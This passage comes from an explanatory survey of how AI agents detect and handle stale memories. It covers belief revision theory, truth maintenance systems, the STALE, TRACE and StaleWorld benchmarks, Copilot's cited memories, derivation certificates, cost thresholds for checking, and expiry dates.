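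Aravanis proves that Katsuno and Mendelzon's own postulates permit some update rules that give the wrong answer in the book example, where the magazine still jumps. A condition of *relevance* rules these out by requiring that an update change only what the new information is about. For an agent, this means a redesign of the shop's panel shouldn't affect lesson B. But a change can have indirect effects, so Aravanis also considers statements of the form "a change in a causes a change in b, provided that c is true". An agent needs this kind of knowledge to see that a broken leg affects advice about cycling to work.

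### Objections to AGM

One objection to AGM is that its Success postulate requires an agent to accept all new information. An agent reads web pages, messages and error logs that may be mistaken or even forged by an attacker, so it shouldn't always accept a single contradiction. In the earlier example of a runner that hung nine times in ten, one clean run raised the probability that it had been repaired only to 53%. AGM makes the agent either accept the repair or not, and as Camargo notes, it does not focus on degrees of conviction.

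Later theories of *non-prioritized* revision drop Success, the requirement that an agent accept every new claim it revises by. In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts only sentences from a set it considers credible. In screened revision, it protects a set of core beliefs and rejects anything that contradicts them. In selective revision, it can accept part of a claim. For example, if it is told that the maintainers have fixed the deadlock, it might accept this for Linux but not for Windows. These theories describe what a cautious agent would do once it knows which claims are credible, but the agent still has to find out which ones are.

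AGM also gives little guidance on repeated changes, and a long-running agent may face hundreds of them. A revision starts from a belief set and a ranking but produces only a new belief set. The agent needs a new ranking to handle the next contradiction, and the basic postulates put almost no limits on how that ranking should relate to the old one. If a shop moves refunds to the Payments page and then moves them back two months later, AGM treats the two moves as separate problems. After the first move, the agent should probably hold its beliefs about the panel less firmly, but AGM doesn't require this.

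A postulate called *Recovery* requires an agent that removes a belief and then adds it back to regain all its original beliefs, which can restore beliefs that no longer have support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later reports that Cleopatra had a child. Under Recovery, the reader would again believe in both the son and the daughter, although only the novel mentioned them. Similarly, an agent that followed Recovery and had dropped several lessons from an unreliable web page would regain too many of them after confirming one general claim.

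The most basic objection is to logical closure, because no agent can store everything that follows from its beliefs. Levi replied that K contains what an agent is committed to believing, not what it actually believes. That may be a reasonable ideal, but Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is computationally intractable in the worst case. Closure also causes a problem when a memory contains a contradiction, such as two current addresses for the same user. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so all inconsistent belief sets are identical.

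*Belief bases* avoid this by storing only the beliefs that an agent holds independently, much like the finite list of entries in an agent's memory. They can also represent differences that are lost in closed sets. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Both therefore expect the party to support the subsidy and Smith to vote for it.

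When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects Smith to vote against it. Two agents with the same lesson in memory can also respond differently to the same change. An agent needs to know why it holds a lesson to decide what to do with it when circumstances change.

### Truth maintenance

A *truth maintenance system*, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979, stores these reasons. It gives each belief one or more *justifications*, which list the other beliefs it rests on. A belief is "in", or currently held, if at least one of its justifications is valid, and "out" otherwise. A justification can also require that some other belief be out. For example, a recorded hang can justify the belief that the runner deadlocks as long as the belief that someone has repaired the runner is out.

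The table shows how this works for lesson B. The last column gives the status of each belief after the agent reads about the repair in the release notes.

| Belief | Rests on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A parallel run hung on March 3. | The log | In | In |
| 2. The maintainers have repaired the runner. | The release notes, once the agent reads them | Out | In |
| 3. The parallel runner deadlocks. | 1, as long as 2 is out | In | Out |
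| 4. Run the tests one file at a time (lesson B). | 3 | In | Out |
| 5. A full test run takes twenty minutes. | 4 | In | Out |
| 6. For a release at 5:00, start the tests at 4:40. | 5 | In | Out |

When belief 2 comes in, belief 3 loses its only valid justification and goes out. Lesson B depends on belief 3, so it goes out too, followed by the twenty-minute estimate and the plan to start at 4:40. The agent doesn't have to search its whole memory for anything related to testing, and such a search might miss the 4:40 plan because the plan doesn't mention the parallel runner.

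The agent keeps belief 1 because the run did hang on March 3. The change therefore works like an update, which leaves beliefs about the past unchanged. If the agent had instead discovered that a full disk caused the hang, it would need to withdraw its inference that the runner was at fault. To make that possible, it should record the assumption "the runner caused the hang" as a separate belief. Withdrawing that assumption would also withdraw anything else that depended on it.

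Suppose the machine also has too little memory to run the tests in parallel, and the agent recorded this as a second justification for lesson B. When the agent reads about the repair, belief 3 goes out, but the lesson, the estimate and the plan stay in because one valid justification is enough to keep the lesson. If an administrator later adds memory, the lesson, the estimate and the plan all go out.

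A belief that is out lacks support but may still be true. When lesson B goes out, the agent no longer has a reason to run single files, but it hasn't yet shown that parallel runs work on its machine, so a time limit still makes sense for the first few. The change is also easy to reverse. If the maintainers retract the release notes, belief 2 goes out and the other four come back in without the agent relearning them.

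All of this requires the agent to have recorded the justifications, and current memory systems often lose this kind of information. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) tested several systems, and most answered questions about a fact's current or previous value better than questions about its source.

Some memory systems also fail to preserve contradictions. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) examined conflicts between memories that no further reasoning could settle. Letta preserved the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, and A-mem and MemOS in fewer than half. An agent can't resolve a conflict, or ask someone about it, if its memory contains only one side.

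### PACMI

*PACMI*, a paper from October 2026, applies truth maintenance to memories written in ordinary language. When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with up to six stored memories and classifies each pair, for example as an update, a contradiction, a duplicate or unrelated. If the evidence replaces a memory, PACMI marks that memory as *superseded*. It then follows recorded links to mark claims the memory supported as *needs verification* and decisions that used those claims as *historical only*. All other memories stay *active*.

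In the example, the agent would mark the belief that the runner deadlocks as superseded, lesson B as needing verification, and the 4:40 plan as historical only. For lesson B, "needing verification" is more useful than Doyle's "out" because the agent should now test whether parallel runs work.

PACMI keeps the text of every memory and uses these labels when it ranks memories for retrieval. For a question about the present, an active memory gains 0.12 points and a superseded one loses 0.22. For a question about the past, the ranking favors old memories instead. PACMI also checks whether a question assumes something that is no longer true, and if it does, adds a correction to the model's prompt.

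The test used 100 cases with three questions each: one about the current state, one that assumed an outdated fact, and one about the past. PACMI made three errors on the 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative, a system that links related notes. But most of this advantage came from checking the assumptions in questions, without which accuracy fell from 99% to 83%. When PACMI did not follow links to dependent memories, the part that comes from truth maintenance, it made 11 errors instead of three, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

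This may be because the test used small memories. Each case had only six old entries, and the model saw up to five entries at a time, almost always including the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences itself. Following links might matter more in a memory with thousands of entries, where the model could retrieve a plan like the one to start at 4:40 without the release notes.

A more serious limitation is that PACMI received a complete graph of which memories depend on which with the test data, while the systems it was compared with did not. Outside the test, an agent would have to record these links when it writes a memory or infer them from the text later, and it would make mistakes either way. The paper suggests repeating the test with links inferred by a language model and with deliberately corrupted links.

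Unlike Doyle's system, PACMI also doesn't check whether a memory has other support, so it could retire lessons that still hold. If several paths lead to a memory, PACMI gives it the most severe label that any of them assigns. If the machine had too little memory, lesson B would still be sound, but PACMI would mark it as needing verification and withdraw the 4:40 plan. The test couldn't reveal this problem because it contained no dependent memory that should have stayed active.

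### Whether language models revise beliefs unaided

A language model might not need recorded dependencies if it could work out what a new observation rules out. STALE, the benchmark with the cyclist who breaks a leg, tests whether models can do this. Chao and colleagues published it in May 2026 with 400 scenarios. Each has an old statement and a newer, conflicting one hidden in a long record of conversations. In half the scenarios, the conflict is direct because both statements concern the same thing, as with the move to Portland. In the other half, the conflict propagates from one thing to another, as with the broken leg and the commute.

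Each scenario comes with three questions. The first asks directly about the old belief, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes the belief still holds, by asking for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third requires the model to use the new information without a reminder, for example to suggest a commute for this week. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to each kind of question. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the benchmark's code repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

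| Conflict and question | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini-3.1-pro | CUPMem (with GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: asked | 30.0 | 35.0 | 50.5 | 76.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Direct: assumed | 0.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 78.0 |
| Direct: applied | 11.0 | 29.0 | 42.5 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 32.0 |
| Propagated: asked | 9.5 | 9.0 | 21.0 | 42.0 | 69.0 | 89.0 |
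| Propagated: assumed | 0.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 14.0 | 75.0 |
| Propagated: applied | 1.5 | 17.0 | 36.5 | 23.0 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
| Overall | 8.7 | 15.7 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 55.2 | 68.0 |

The best model without a memory system, Gemini-3.1-pro, scored 55.2% overall. It recognized 92% of direct conflicts when asked about them, but when the corresponding questions relied on the outdated assumption, it rejected that assumption only 30% of the time. The same weakness would affect how agents apply lessons. If a developer writes "run the tests one file at a time, as usual", the instruction is based on lesson B still being valid, and a model may comply even if it has read about the repair.

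Memory systems designed to retrieve relevant records didn't solve the problem. LightMem, the best existing system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the questions that assumed an outdated fact. Even then, the model answered 99% of these questions wrongly. LightMem could have dealt with the conflict earlier, when the new evidence arrived. The old memory was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3.3% of these old memories for an update.

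Chao and colleagues also measured attention in two Qwen models, which is how much one part of the text influences the processing of another. They found clear attention from the question to both conversations, but much less from the newer conversation to the older one. This suggests that the models mostly didn't reconcile the two conversations before a question arrived, though attention patterns don't prove what caused an answer.

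CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, checks old memories when it stores new information. It extracts possible changes in the user's situation, then searches for old memories on the same subject and on subjects the change might affect. If the user moves to another city, for instance, it would look at memories about commuting. A language model then decides whether to keep each old memory, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. When CUPMem answers a question, it treats only active memories as currently true.

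When a change happens, CUPMem has a model predict the consequences, using a fixed list of subjects to guide the search. Unlike Doyle's system, it doesn't need a record of what each memory depends on. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gain on questions that contained outdated assumptions. On questions that required using the new information, CUPMem scored 32% and 43%, compared with 71% and 55% for Gemini-3.1-pro. The results don't show whether this gap comes from GPT-4o-mini being the weaker model or from the memory system.

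Every scenario in STALE contains an outdated memory, so a system that treated all old memories as outdated could do well on the first two kinds of question. CUPMem's score therefore doesn't show that it keeps memories that are still accurate. The record also always contains evidence of the change, so STALE doesn't test what happens when no memory reflects a change.

These scores are from the first half of 2026, and the strongest models available now probably do better. A September 2026 study, *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues), turned the propagated conflicts into episodes in which an agent leaves a team, four other agents change the shared plans, and the first agent returns with its old memory. With no special treatment of outdated memories, Gemini-3-flash scored 70.3%, Qwen3.5-122B 28.3% and DeepSeek-v4-flash 22.1%, so performance still varied widely between models. The scores don't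 measure progress, because the modified test may be easier than the original, where the larger Gemini-3.1-pro averaged only 46% on propagated conflicts.

TRACE, the method in the study, makes the check when the agent returns. It first scans for events that might undermine a memory, then decides whether each one does. This raised the three scores to 88.8%, 52.3% and 54.4%. On a smaller set of episodes with the Qwen model, CUPMem, which revises memories as information comes in, reached 80.6% compared with 58.9% for TRACE. But it used about two million tokens, or pieces of text, per episode, four times as many as TRACE. Revising memories this way can thus be more accurate, but it uses tokens on many judgments that no later task may need.

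Xiong, Zhang and colleagues also measured whether TRACE kept memories that were still valid. In a separate test built from group discussions, it kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected 98% to 99% of the invalid information, depending on the model. Starting with an empty memory rejected all the invalid information but lost all the valid information. In another test, where new information explicitly replaced the old, TRACE had no consistent advantage over simpler memory systems.

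### When one reason goes but another remains

STALE shows that models often keep beliefs they should give up. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, November 2026) tested ten open-weight models on cases where a conclusion loses one of its reasons, and found that models also drop beliefs they should have kept.

In the simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose B has priority and scores 9, while A scores 7 and C scores 5. The model correctly chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, but B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In a matching set of cases, another candidate scores higher, so the model should change its answer.

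All ten models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Many seemed to treat the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against B. In Doyle's terms, they failed to check for a second justification.

Brief written reasoning before answering raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Two tests of logical inference showed the same pattern as the simple task. In a test of tracking people and objects, however, the models did slightly worse when the answer should change, so the bias isn't universal.

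An agent with this bias could wrongly retire lesson B. If it learned that the maintainers had fixed the deadlock, it might switch to parallel runs even though its machine had too little memory for them. The risk is highest for well-supported lessons, since they are the most likely to have another reason left after one is removed. The study tested fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters, that chose from a few fixed answers, so it is uncertain how often a stronger agent would make this mistake in open-ended work.

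The results of STALE and of the later study by Park and colleagues can both be true, because the tests present the change differently. In STALE, nobody mentions that the old statement is out of date, and the models often fail to notice. In the later study, the user explicitly withdraws a statement, and the models often react too strongly. In both cases, the model often seems to respond to how the change is worded when it should work out what the remaining evidence supports.

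When Park and colleagues told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, accuracy on answers that should stay the same rose by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across the four tests. Additional training on examples from the same test raised it by 31 to 53 points, but training on the simple task alone raised it by only 2 to 6 points on the other three tests. A truth maintenance system would handle the simple task without any training, because B's score would be listed as a reason that still held. This method works for an agent's lessons only if the agent recorded the second reason before it lost the first.

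## Checking a lesson against the world before using it

Recording the reasons for a lesson helps an agent only if it finds out when one of them no longer holds. Lesson C tells the agent to pay Ana by phone number, and the agent may never find out that the number now belongs to someone else. No message arrives when this happens, so a system that reviews old memories whenever it stores a new one isn't prompted to review this one. The agent's beliefs don't contradict one another, and its records show only successful payments.

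Ren and Zhang open their study of silent changes with a nearly identical case. They argue that an agent can discover such a change only by querying the live environment just before using the memory. Better memory search doesn't solve the problem. In one of their tests, search found the right note for reworded requests about 95% of the time, and the agent succeeded on 91.7% of tasks in an unchanged world. After silent changes, search worked just as well, but the agent succeeded on only 25.6% of tasks.

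A *check before use* tests whether the conditions a lesson depends on still hold in the live environment, just before the agent acts on the lesson. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends treating every retrieved memory as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it this way. Its example is Claude Code, a coding agent that keeps lasting notes about a project in a file but can also search and read the current code. An agent has to know where to look to check a lesson, so it needs to store that information with the lesson.

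### Copilot's citations

In January, GitHub (2026) released a preview of a memory with such checks for its coding assistant, Copilot. Copilot stores each memory as a fact, a reason and *citations*, which are references to the lines of code that support the fact. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a pull request (a proposed code change) notices that the same version number appears in the client, the server and the documentation. It stores the fact that the three must match, the reason (a mismatch can break integrations), and the file and line number of each.

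At the start of a session, GitHub Copilot adds the project's most recent memories to the agent's prompt, with instructions to check the lines a memory cites before applying it. If the lines are missing or contradict the memory, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If they support the memory and it proves useful, the agent should store it again, which renews its date. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days.

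GitHub considered cleaning up the store in the background instead, but expected this to be complex and expensive. The agent would still need to check each memory before using it, because a project usually has several branches, or parallel versions. A logging convention from one branch may never reach the others, so a memory of it can be right in one branch and wrong in another. Looking up a few lines added no significant delay in GitHub's tests.

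GitHub then compared real users with and without the memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without. Positive feedback on Copilot's code reviews was 77% with memory and 75% without. Chance is unlikely to explain either difference. But GitHub compared checked memory with no memory, so the results don't show how much the checks contributed. Unchecked memory might also have raised the merge rate, especially if few memories were stale.

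GitHub tested the checks directly by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents consistently found and corrected them, but gives no figures. These memories were easy to catch, since an agent that looked up the citations would find nothing to support them. A stale memory whose cited lines are still in place would be harder to catch.

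### What a citation leaves unchecked

In March, GitHub promised in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) that, thanks to these checks, "stale or inaccurate context is never used." Citations can't guarantee that, because the three lines in GitHub's example show only that the version numbers match today, not that they must. If the team decides to number the documentation separately, the numbers may still match until the next release, and all three citations will pass the check until then.

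Other lessons depend on something outside the code. An agent could support lesson B, about running tests one file at a time, by citing the line that sets the test runner's version. But if the project uses whatever version is installed on the machine, an upgrade won't change any line the agent could cite.

GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) announced memories that aren't based on code, such as how a developer likes to structure pull requests. These memories may cite quotations from the user, and according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot uses its "best judgment" about whether a preference still applies. A quotation remains accurate after the user changes their mind, so it shows only what the user once wanted.

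A citation can also stay accurate after something the cited result depends on fails. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that remembers that a software library passed verification. The library depends on a component signed with a certain key. Many sessions later, a security notice revokes the key without mentioning the library. The old result still records the test accurately, but the library would now fail that test.

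In simulated histories, agents with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had failed for a reason further back in their chain of dependencies. A system called Tether, which records what each result depends on, much as truth maintenance does, reduced this to 0.3%. The figure rose to between 9% and 22% when the conversation mentioned the dependencies in a different session from the result. Tether also works only if notice of a change arrives, so it wouldn't help with an unannounced one.

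Finally, an agent may not look up the citation. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six memories from an earlier agent and let them look up the sources of two. One memory was a warning against repeating a discount that had cost the company customers, but its source included a later record that withdrew the warning. The models looked up this source only about one time in five, and about three times in four they made the decision that fitted the old warning.

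When the models did look at the new record, they almost always followed it. In the main test, replacing one of their two chosen lookups with the source of the warning raised correct decisions from 34 to 145 out of 150. In a similar test, a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that limit a possible course of action worked about as well. These results matter for lessons like B, which steer an agent away from the experience that would correct them. With four lookups instead of two, the models checked the warning 88.7% of the time, so checks that take little effort, like Copilot's, should be less prone to this problem.

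### Certificates

Ren and Zhang's *Derivation-Certificate Memory* has a program run the check, so the model can't skip it. A stored note contains the original request, the answer or target that the agent worked out, and a *certificate*. The certificate is a list of read-only queries f₁, …, f_r, along with the value v_j that each query returned when the agent wrote the note. Before the agent uses the note in the current state of the world, W, the program repeats the queries. It accepts the note only if

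f_j(W) = v_j for every j from 1 to r.

For lesson C, a query could look up which account the payment service has on file for the phone number, and the stored value would be the identifier of Ana's account. After the new holder signs up, the query returns a different identifier, so the agent sets the note aside and works out again whom to pay. Before running any queries, the program also checks that the stored answer follows from the stored values, which catches some corrupted notes with almost no computation.

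An *exact certificate* covers everything the answer depends on. If the agent has counted the items on a shopping list, the certificate can store a fingerprint of the list, which is a short code that changes whenever the text does. As long as the fingerprint is the same, the count hasn't changed.

Some answers depend on so much data that checking all of it takes too much work. An exact certificate for the most-played song in a library, for example, has to cover every song's play count. A *bounded certificate* stores only the list of songs and the details of the top three. The check fails if someone adds or removes a song, or if the details of one of those three change.

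Suppose the top three songs have 90, 80 and 70 plays, and a song in fortieth place jumps from 5 plays to 200. The list of songs and the three stored counts haven't changed, so the bounded certificate passes and the agent gives the old answer. Ren and Zhang tested 18 such jumps. The bounded certificates caught none of them, while the exact ones caught all 18 but used an average of 27.6 queries, compared with 8.8 for the bounded ones. Neither kind needed a language model, so even the exact check took much less computation than solving the task again.

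### Results on StaleWorld

*StaleWorld*, Ren and Zhang's benchmark, runs each task six times in simulated apps for payments, messages, music, email and notes. The agent's memory carries over from one run to the next. The data that determine the answer stay the same in one version of the test, while in the other the researchers silently alter them after the third run. The table covers the last three runs of 700 tasks. The researchers counted wrong-target actions, which include payments and messages to the wrong person, in 849 runs after the change. Cost combines queries, model calls and the amount of text the model processes.

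| Memory | Success, unchanged world | Success, changed world | Wrong-target actions after change | Cost per success after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.9% | 1 | 219.3 |
| Plain retrieval | 83.4% | 18.4% | 143 | 379.1 |
| Certificates | 80.7% | 70.6% | 1 | 162.9 |

In the changed world, the agent succeeded only slightly more often with certificates than with no memory, but at a 26% lower cost. Immediately after the change, its success rate was slightly lower with certificates (65.7%) than without memory (70.1%). By the last two runs, the agent had stored new notes, and its success rate was higher with certificates (73.1%) than without memory (68.3%).

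When Ren and Zhang removed the check but kept the rest of the system, success in the first run after the change fell from 65.7% to 8.0%, and wrong-target actions rose from 1 to 111. This is strong evidence that the check itself provided the protection. Success rates alone don't show all of the harm. On tasks that consisted only of actions, plain retrieval succeeded 43.3% of the time after the change and certificates 40.6%, but plain retrieval made nearly all the wrong-target actions.

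These certificates were close to ideal, however. Ren and Zhang designed the queries for each type of task themselves and confirmed before the experiment that each certificate would fail after the planned change, so it is unsurprising that the certificates rejected all 537 outdated notes in the first run after the change. It is more informative that none of 3,271 checks failed when only irrelevant data changed, which means the checks would have caused no false retirements.

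In another version, the model writes its own check after solving a task. The system accepts the check only if it changes no data, finishes within 15 seconds, makes at least two queries and uses clearly fewer resources than solving the task. The model produced usable checks for 54 of the 87 tasks for which the researchers had designed no queries. After the change, the checks rejected 34 of 37 outdated notes. They missed the other three because the checks left out a secondary premise. The agent succeeded 55.9% of the time, compared with 55.2% without memory and 36.8% with plain retrieval.

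### When a check is worth its cost

A check costs something even when the lesson turns out to be sound. Let p be the probability that the lesson is stale, c the cost of a check, R the cost of reusing the lesson, S the cost of solving the task afresh, and L the loss from acting on a stale lesson. If the check is always right, the expected costs are

trust the lesson: R + p·L

check it first: c + (1 − p)·R + p·S

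solve afresh: S

Checking costs less than trusting if c + p·(S − R) < p·L, which rearranges to

p > c / (L − S + R),

provided that the denominator is positive. Suppose a check costs 1, an error 100, solving afresh 20 and reuse 2. The threshold is then 1/82, or about 1.2%. Checking also costs less than solving afresh as long as p is below 1 − 1/18, or about 94%, so the agent should check in nearly all cases where it has any real doubt.

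For lesson C, an error could be far worse. If L is 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.1%. With lesson A, "Click Refund in the Orders tab," the agent notices at once if the button is gone and can then solve the task from scratch. L is therefore only 20, the same as S, and the threshold rises to 50%. Following lesson A is itself a quick test, so the agent gains little from a separate check.

The probability p grows with the time since the last check. If the chance of a relevant change is 1 in 1,000 each day, p reaches 1.2% after about 12 days. With the original costs, an agent that uses the lesson daily could check it about every 12 days, while one that uses it monthly should check it before each use.

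Ren and Zhang describe another 2026 system, VAIL, that attaches an executable check to each memory and always runs it, however much work it takes. On 100 tasks, their stand-in for VAIL succeeded 71.0% of the time after changes, compared with 71.7% for certificates with a limit on checking work, and the two took nearly the same amount of work. The limit made little difference there because nearly every check took much less work than solving the task. In a separate simulation, checking took about half as much work as solving afresh when an answer depended on a single record, but just as much when it combined many records.

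The cost rule assumes that checks are never wrong and that the agent has to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also covers unreliable checks and the option of declining to act. In its example, an agent stored a shipping address 60 days ago. The agent can use the address unchecked for routine printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. A check is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does.

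Suppose the address has a 5% chance of being wrong, the check is right 90% of the time, and declining to ship costs $10. If the check contradicts the address, the chance of an error rises to 0.045/0.14, or 32%. Shipping is still better if a wrong delivery costs less than 10/0.32, or about $31, so the check is pointless for such a shipment. If the check confirms the address, the chance of an error falls to 0.005/0.86, or 0.58%. Declining is still better if a wrong delivery costs more than about $1,700, so the agent should decline such a shipment without running this check, or find a more reliable check.

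Checking everything can badly hurt an agent's performance when checks are unreliable or stop it from acting. Wang and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps on which StaleWorld is also based. An agent that never checked completed 35.5% of tasks, and 19.0% of the cases they assessed ended in a harmful action. With every available check, the share of cases ending in a harmful action fell to 6.3%, but the agent carried out only 55% of the safe actions it had proposed and completed 11.0% of tasks. When checks were chosen by their value, the agent completed 28.0% of tasks, and 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action.

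### Expiry dates

An expiry date is simpler, since the agent drops a lesson after a fixed time without checking anything. Ren and Zhang compared expiry dates with certificates over ten runs of 49 tasks. Irrelevant data changed first and relevant data later, at times that varied between tasks. They tested an improved version of the certificates, which shows the agent what has changed when a check fails and can replay a stored procedure when the check passes.

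| Rule | Success after relevant changes | Model calls per run during irrelevant changes | Cost per success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, no expiry | 12.0% | 2.97 | 88.2 |
| Expiry after 2 runs | 69.6% | 7.05 | 112.9 |
| Expiry after 3 runs | 70.1% | 5.57 | 99.1 |
| Expiry after 4 runs | 65.8% | 4.87 | 91.3 |
| Certificates | 89.1% | 0.94 | 58.9 |

The expiry dates prevented many errors, but they also made the agent relearn lessons that were still correct. If something changed just after the agent relearned a lesson, it could still use the outdated lesson until the next expiry date. A longer expiry period reduced unnecessary relearning but let the agent use outdated lessons for longer.

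The cost rule gives the same result. An agent that can't check a lesson must either trust it or solve the task afresh, and solving afresh is worthwhile for a single use only if p is above (S − R)/L. With the original costs, that threshold is 18%, compared with 1.2% when the agent can check. At one change per 1,000 days, p takes about 200 days to reach 18%. The best expiry date would be somewhat earlier, because solving afresh also renews the lesson for later uses, but the agent would still have to accept a much higher risk than one that can check.

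Copilot's 28-day limit mainly removes unused memories. The timer may restart whenever Copilot validates and uses an entry, so a memory in daily use may never expire. Only its citations would then protect against staleness. A lesson that the agent needs once a year would disappear eleven months before its next use.

Expiry dates work better when the date is part of what the agent learned. If an access key lasts 90 days or a promotion ends on December 31, the lesson depends on that time limit, and the agent can check whether it has passed.

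### Probing after a surprise

*GLOVE* stores the outcome of each action in each situation and compares new outcomes with these records. After a set number of consecutive outcomes that were rare in the past, it repeats the action to find out what happens now, then replaces the old records with the new outcomes. It needs no list of premises or expiry date. After a change to a simulated shop, the success rate of an agent that used Voyager's memory design fell from 85% to zero. With GLOVE added, the agent succeeded 90% of the time.

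If an action always has the same result, repeating it once is enough. When results vary, reliable estimates require many trials. For an action with K possible outcomes, the number of repetitions that guarantees a total error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ is

2(K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

Estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 220 repetitions (K = 2, ε = 0.2, δ = 0.05). The formula is conservative, and the method can start with a few repetitions and add more if the inconsistency persists.

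An agent can't safely repeat an irreversible or dangerous action, such as a payment, just to check a memory. In these cases, GLOVE stops using the contradicted memory and waits for similar situations to arise naturally or for other evidence. In FrozenLake, a game in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, waiting delayed recovery from episode 26 to 32 after one change and from 45 to 54 after another.

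In the same game, retesting specific memories worked better than forgetting by a fixed rule. After the first change, moving down led into a hole, and after the second it was safe again. An agent whose memory kept only the latest outcome never tried moving down in 381 actions after the second change and failed all 20 episodes, another example of the hot stove effect. An agent whose memory was cleared periodically did rediscover the move and succeeded in 7 episodes, but it also lost good memories and had succeeded in only 5 of 20 after the first change. With GLOVE, which retests records that appear stale, the agent succeeded in 16 episodes after the first change and 15 after the second.

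GLOVE wouldn't protect Ana's payments, because a misdirected payment produces no surprise. The paper acknowledges that no method based on experience can detect a change that affects neither what happens nor the feedback. A certificate can detect this change because it checks the account on file instead of waiting for the payment's outcome.

### Which lessons an agent can check

StaleWorld mainly tests stored answers and targets, such as a total or the recipient of a payment. These depend on particular records, which a program can reread. A lesson is advice, and the assumptions behind it are often harder to find.

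Even for lesson C, whether a check works depends on where the agent looks. In StaleWorld, a reassigned number shows up in a contacts database that the agent can query. But if the phone company reassigns Ana's number, the agent's own contact list still shows it under her name, so checking that list would miss the change. The payment service's account record would show the change, but the agent could use it only if the service reveals it before payment. Otherwise the agent would have to ask Ana through another channel.

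For lesson B, the agent can store the version of the test runner that hung. If the version has changed, the check fails and the agent has a reason to retry the parallel runner, though the new version may still hang. The lesson may also be out of date when the check passes, because the machine's memory limit can change while the version stays the same. The agent could add the memory limit and the operating system to the certificate, but each extra premise would cause more retests after irrelevant changes.

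Suppose a check catches only a share d of the cases in which the lesson is stale, and never rejects a sound lesson. The threshold then becomes

p > c / (d·(L − S + R)).

If the check catches only half of stale lessons (d = 0.5) and the costs stay as before, the chance of staleness at which checking becomes worthwhile rises from 1.2% to 2.4%, so even a poor check is often worth making. But if the agent thought there was a 10% chance that the lesson was stale, a passed check would lower this only to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, which may still be too high when acting on a stale lesson would be a serious mistake.

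When a check fails on a precaution, the agent should keep following the precaution while it investigates. For example, Lesson D, "Don't run the cleanup script during the nightly backup," could include a fingerprint of the script's code. If the fingerprint changes, the agent should read the new code or test the script in a sandbox before it drops the lesson. If it set the lesson aside immediately, as it would an outdated answer, it might run the script during the next backup.

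A certificate can also miss a better option. The lesson "Export the orders and add them up" is sound until the shop introduces a report that shows the total. The same thing happened in the deep jump, when a song that the certificate didn't cover overtook the ones it did. An agent could store a list of the available tools and check for additions, as a bounded certificate does with songs. That would catch the new report, but it would catch an improvement to an existing tool, such as the repaired test runner, only if the agent also stored the tool's version.

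An agent often has no record it can query to find out whether advice about a person still holds. "This reviewer prefers small changes" may rest on a dozen past reviews, which will remain unchanged even if the reviewer's preference changes. The agent can ask the reviewer, but this takes the reviewer's time and patience. Otherwise, it has to wait for enough rejected changes to notice the difference.

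## Deleting, archiving, narrowing or rewriting a lesson

An agent that finds a stale lesson can delete it permanently, archive it outside active use as a copy it can restore, narrow it by adding a condition, or rewrite it to fit the new circumstances. The wrong choice can cause problems even when the agent is right that something has changed. If it deletes a lesson a week before the old conditions return, it has to learn the lesson again, and if it rewrites one carelessly, it can lose the part that was still correct.

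Researchers in *case-based reasoning* were working on this choice by the 1990s. A case-based system solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar problem it has already solved. Schack (2023), in *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*, compares this to a judge applying precedents. The store of solved problems, or *case base*, grows as the system works, and keeping it useful is called *case-base maintenance*. A case records one problem and its solution, so it is more specific than most lessons, but the question of what to keep is much the same.

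### The utility problem

A larger memory can make an agent worse even if every entry is correct, because the agent has to search it. The *utility problem* arises when the cost of searching for knowledge outweighs the benefit of using it. In 1990, the computer scientist Steven Minton proposed scoring each stored item by

utility = (how often it applies × average saving) − cost of matching

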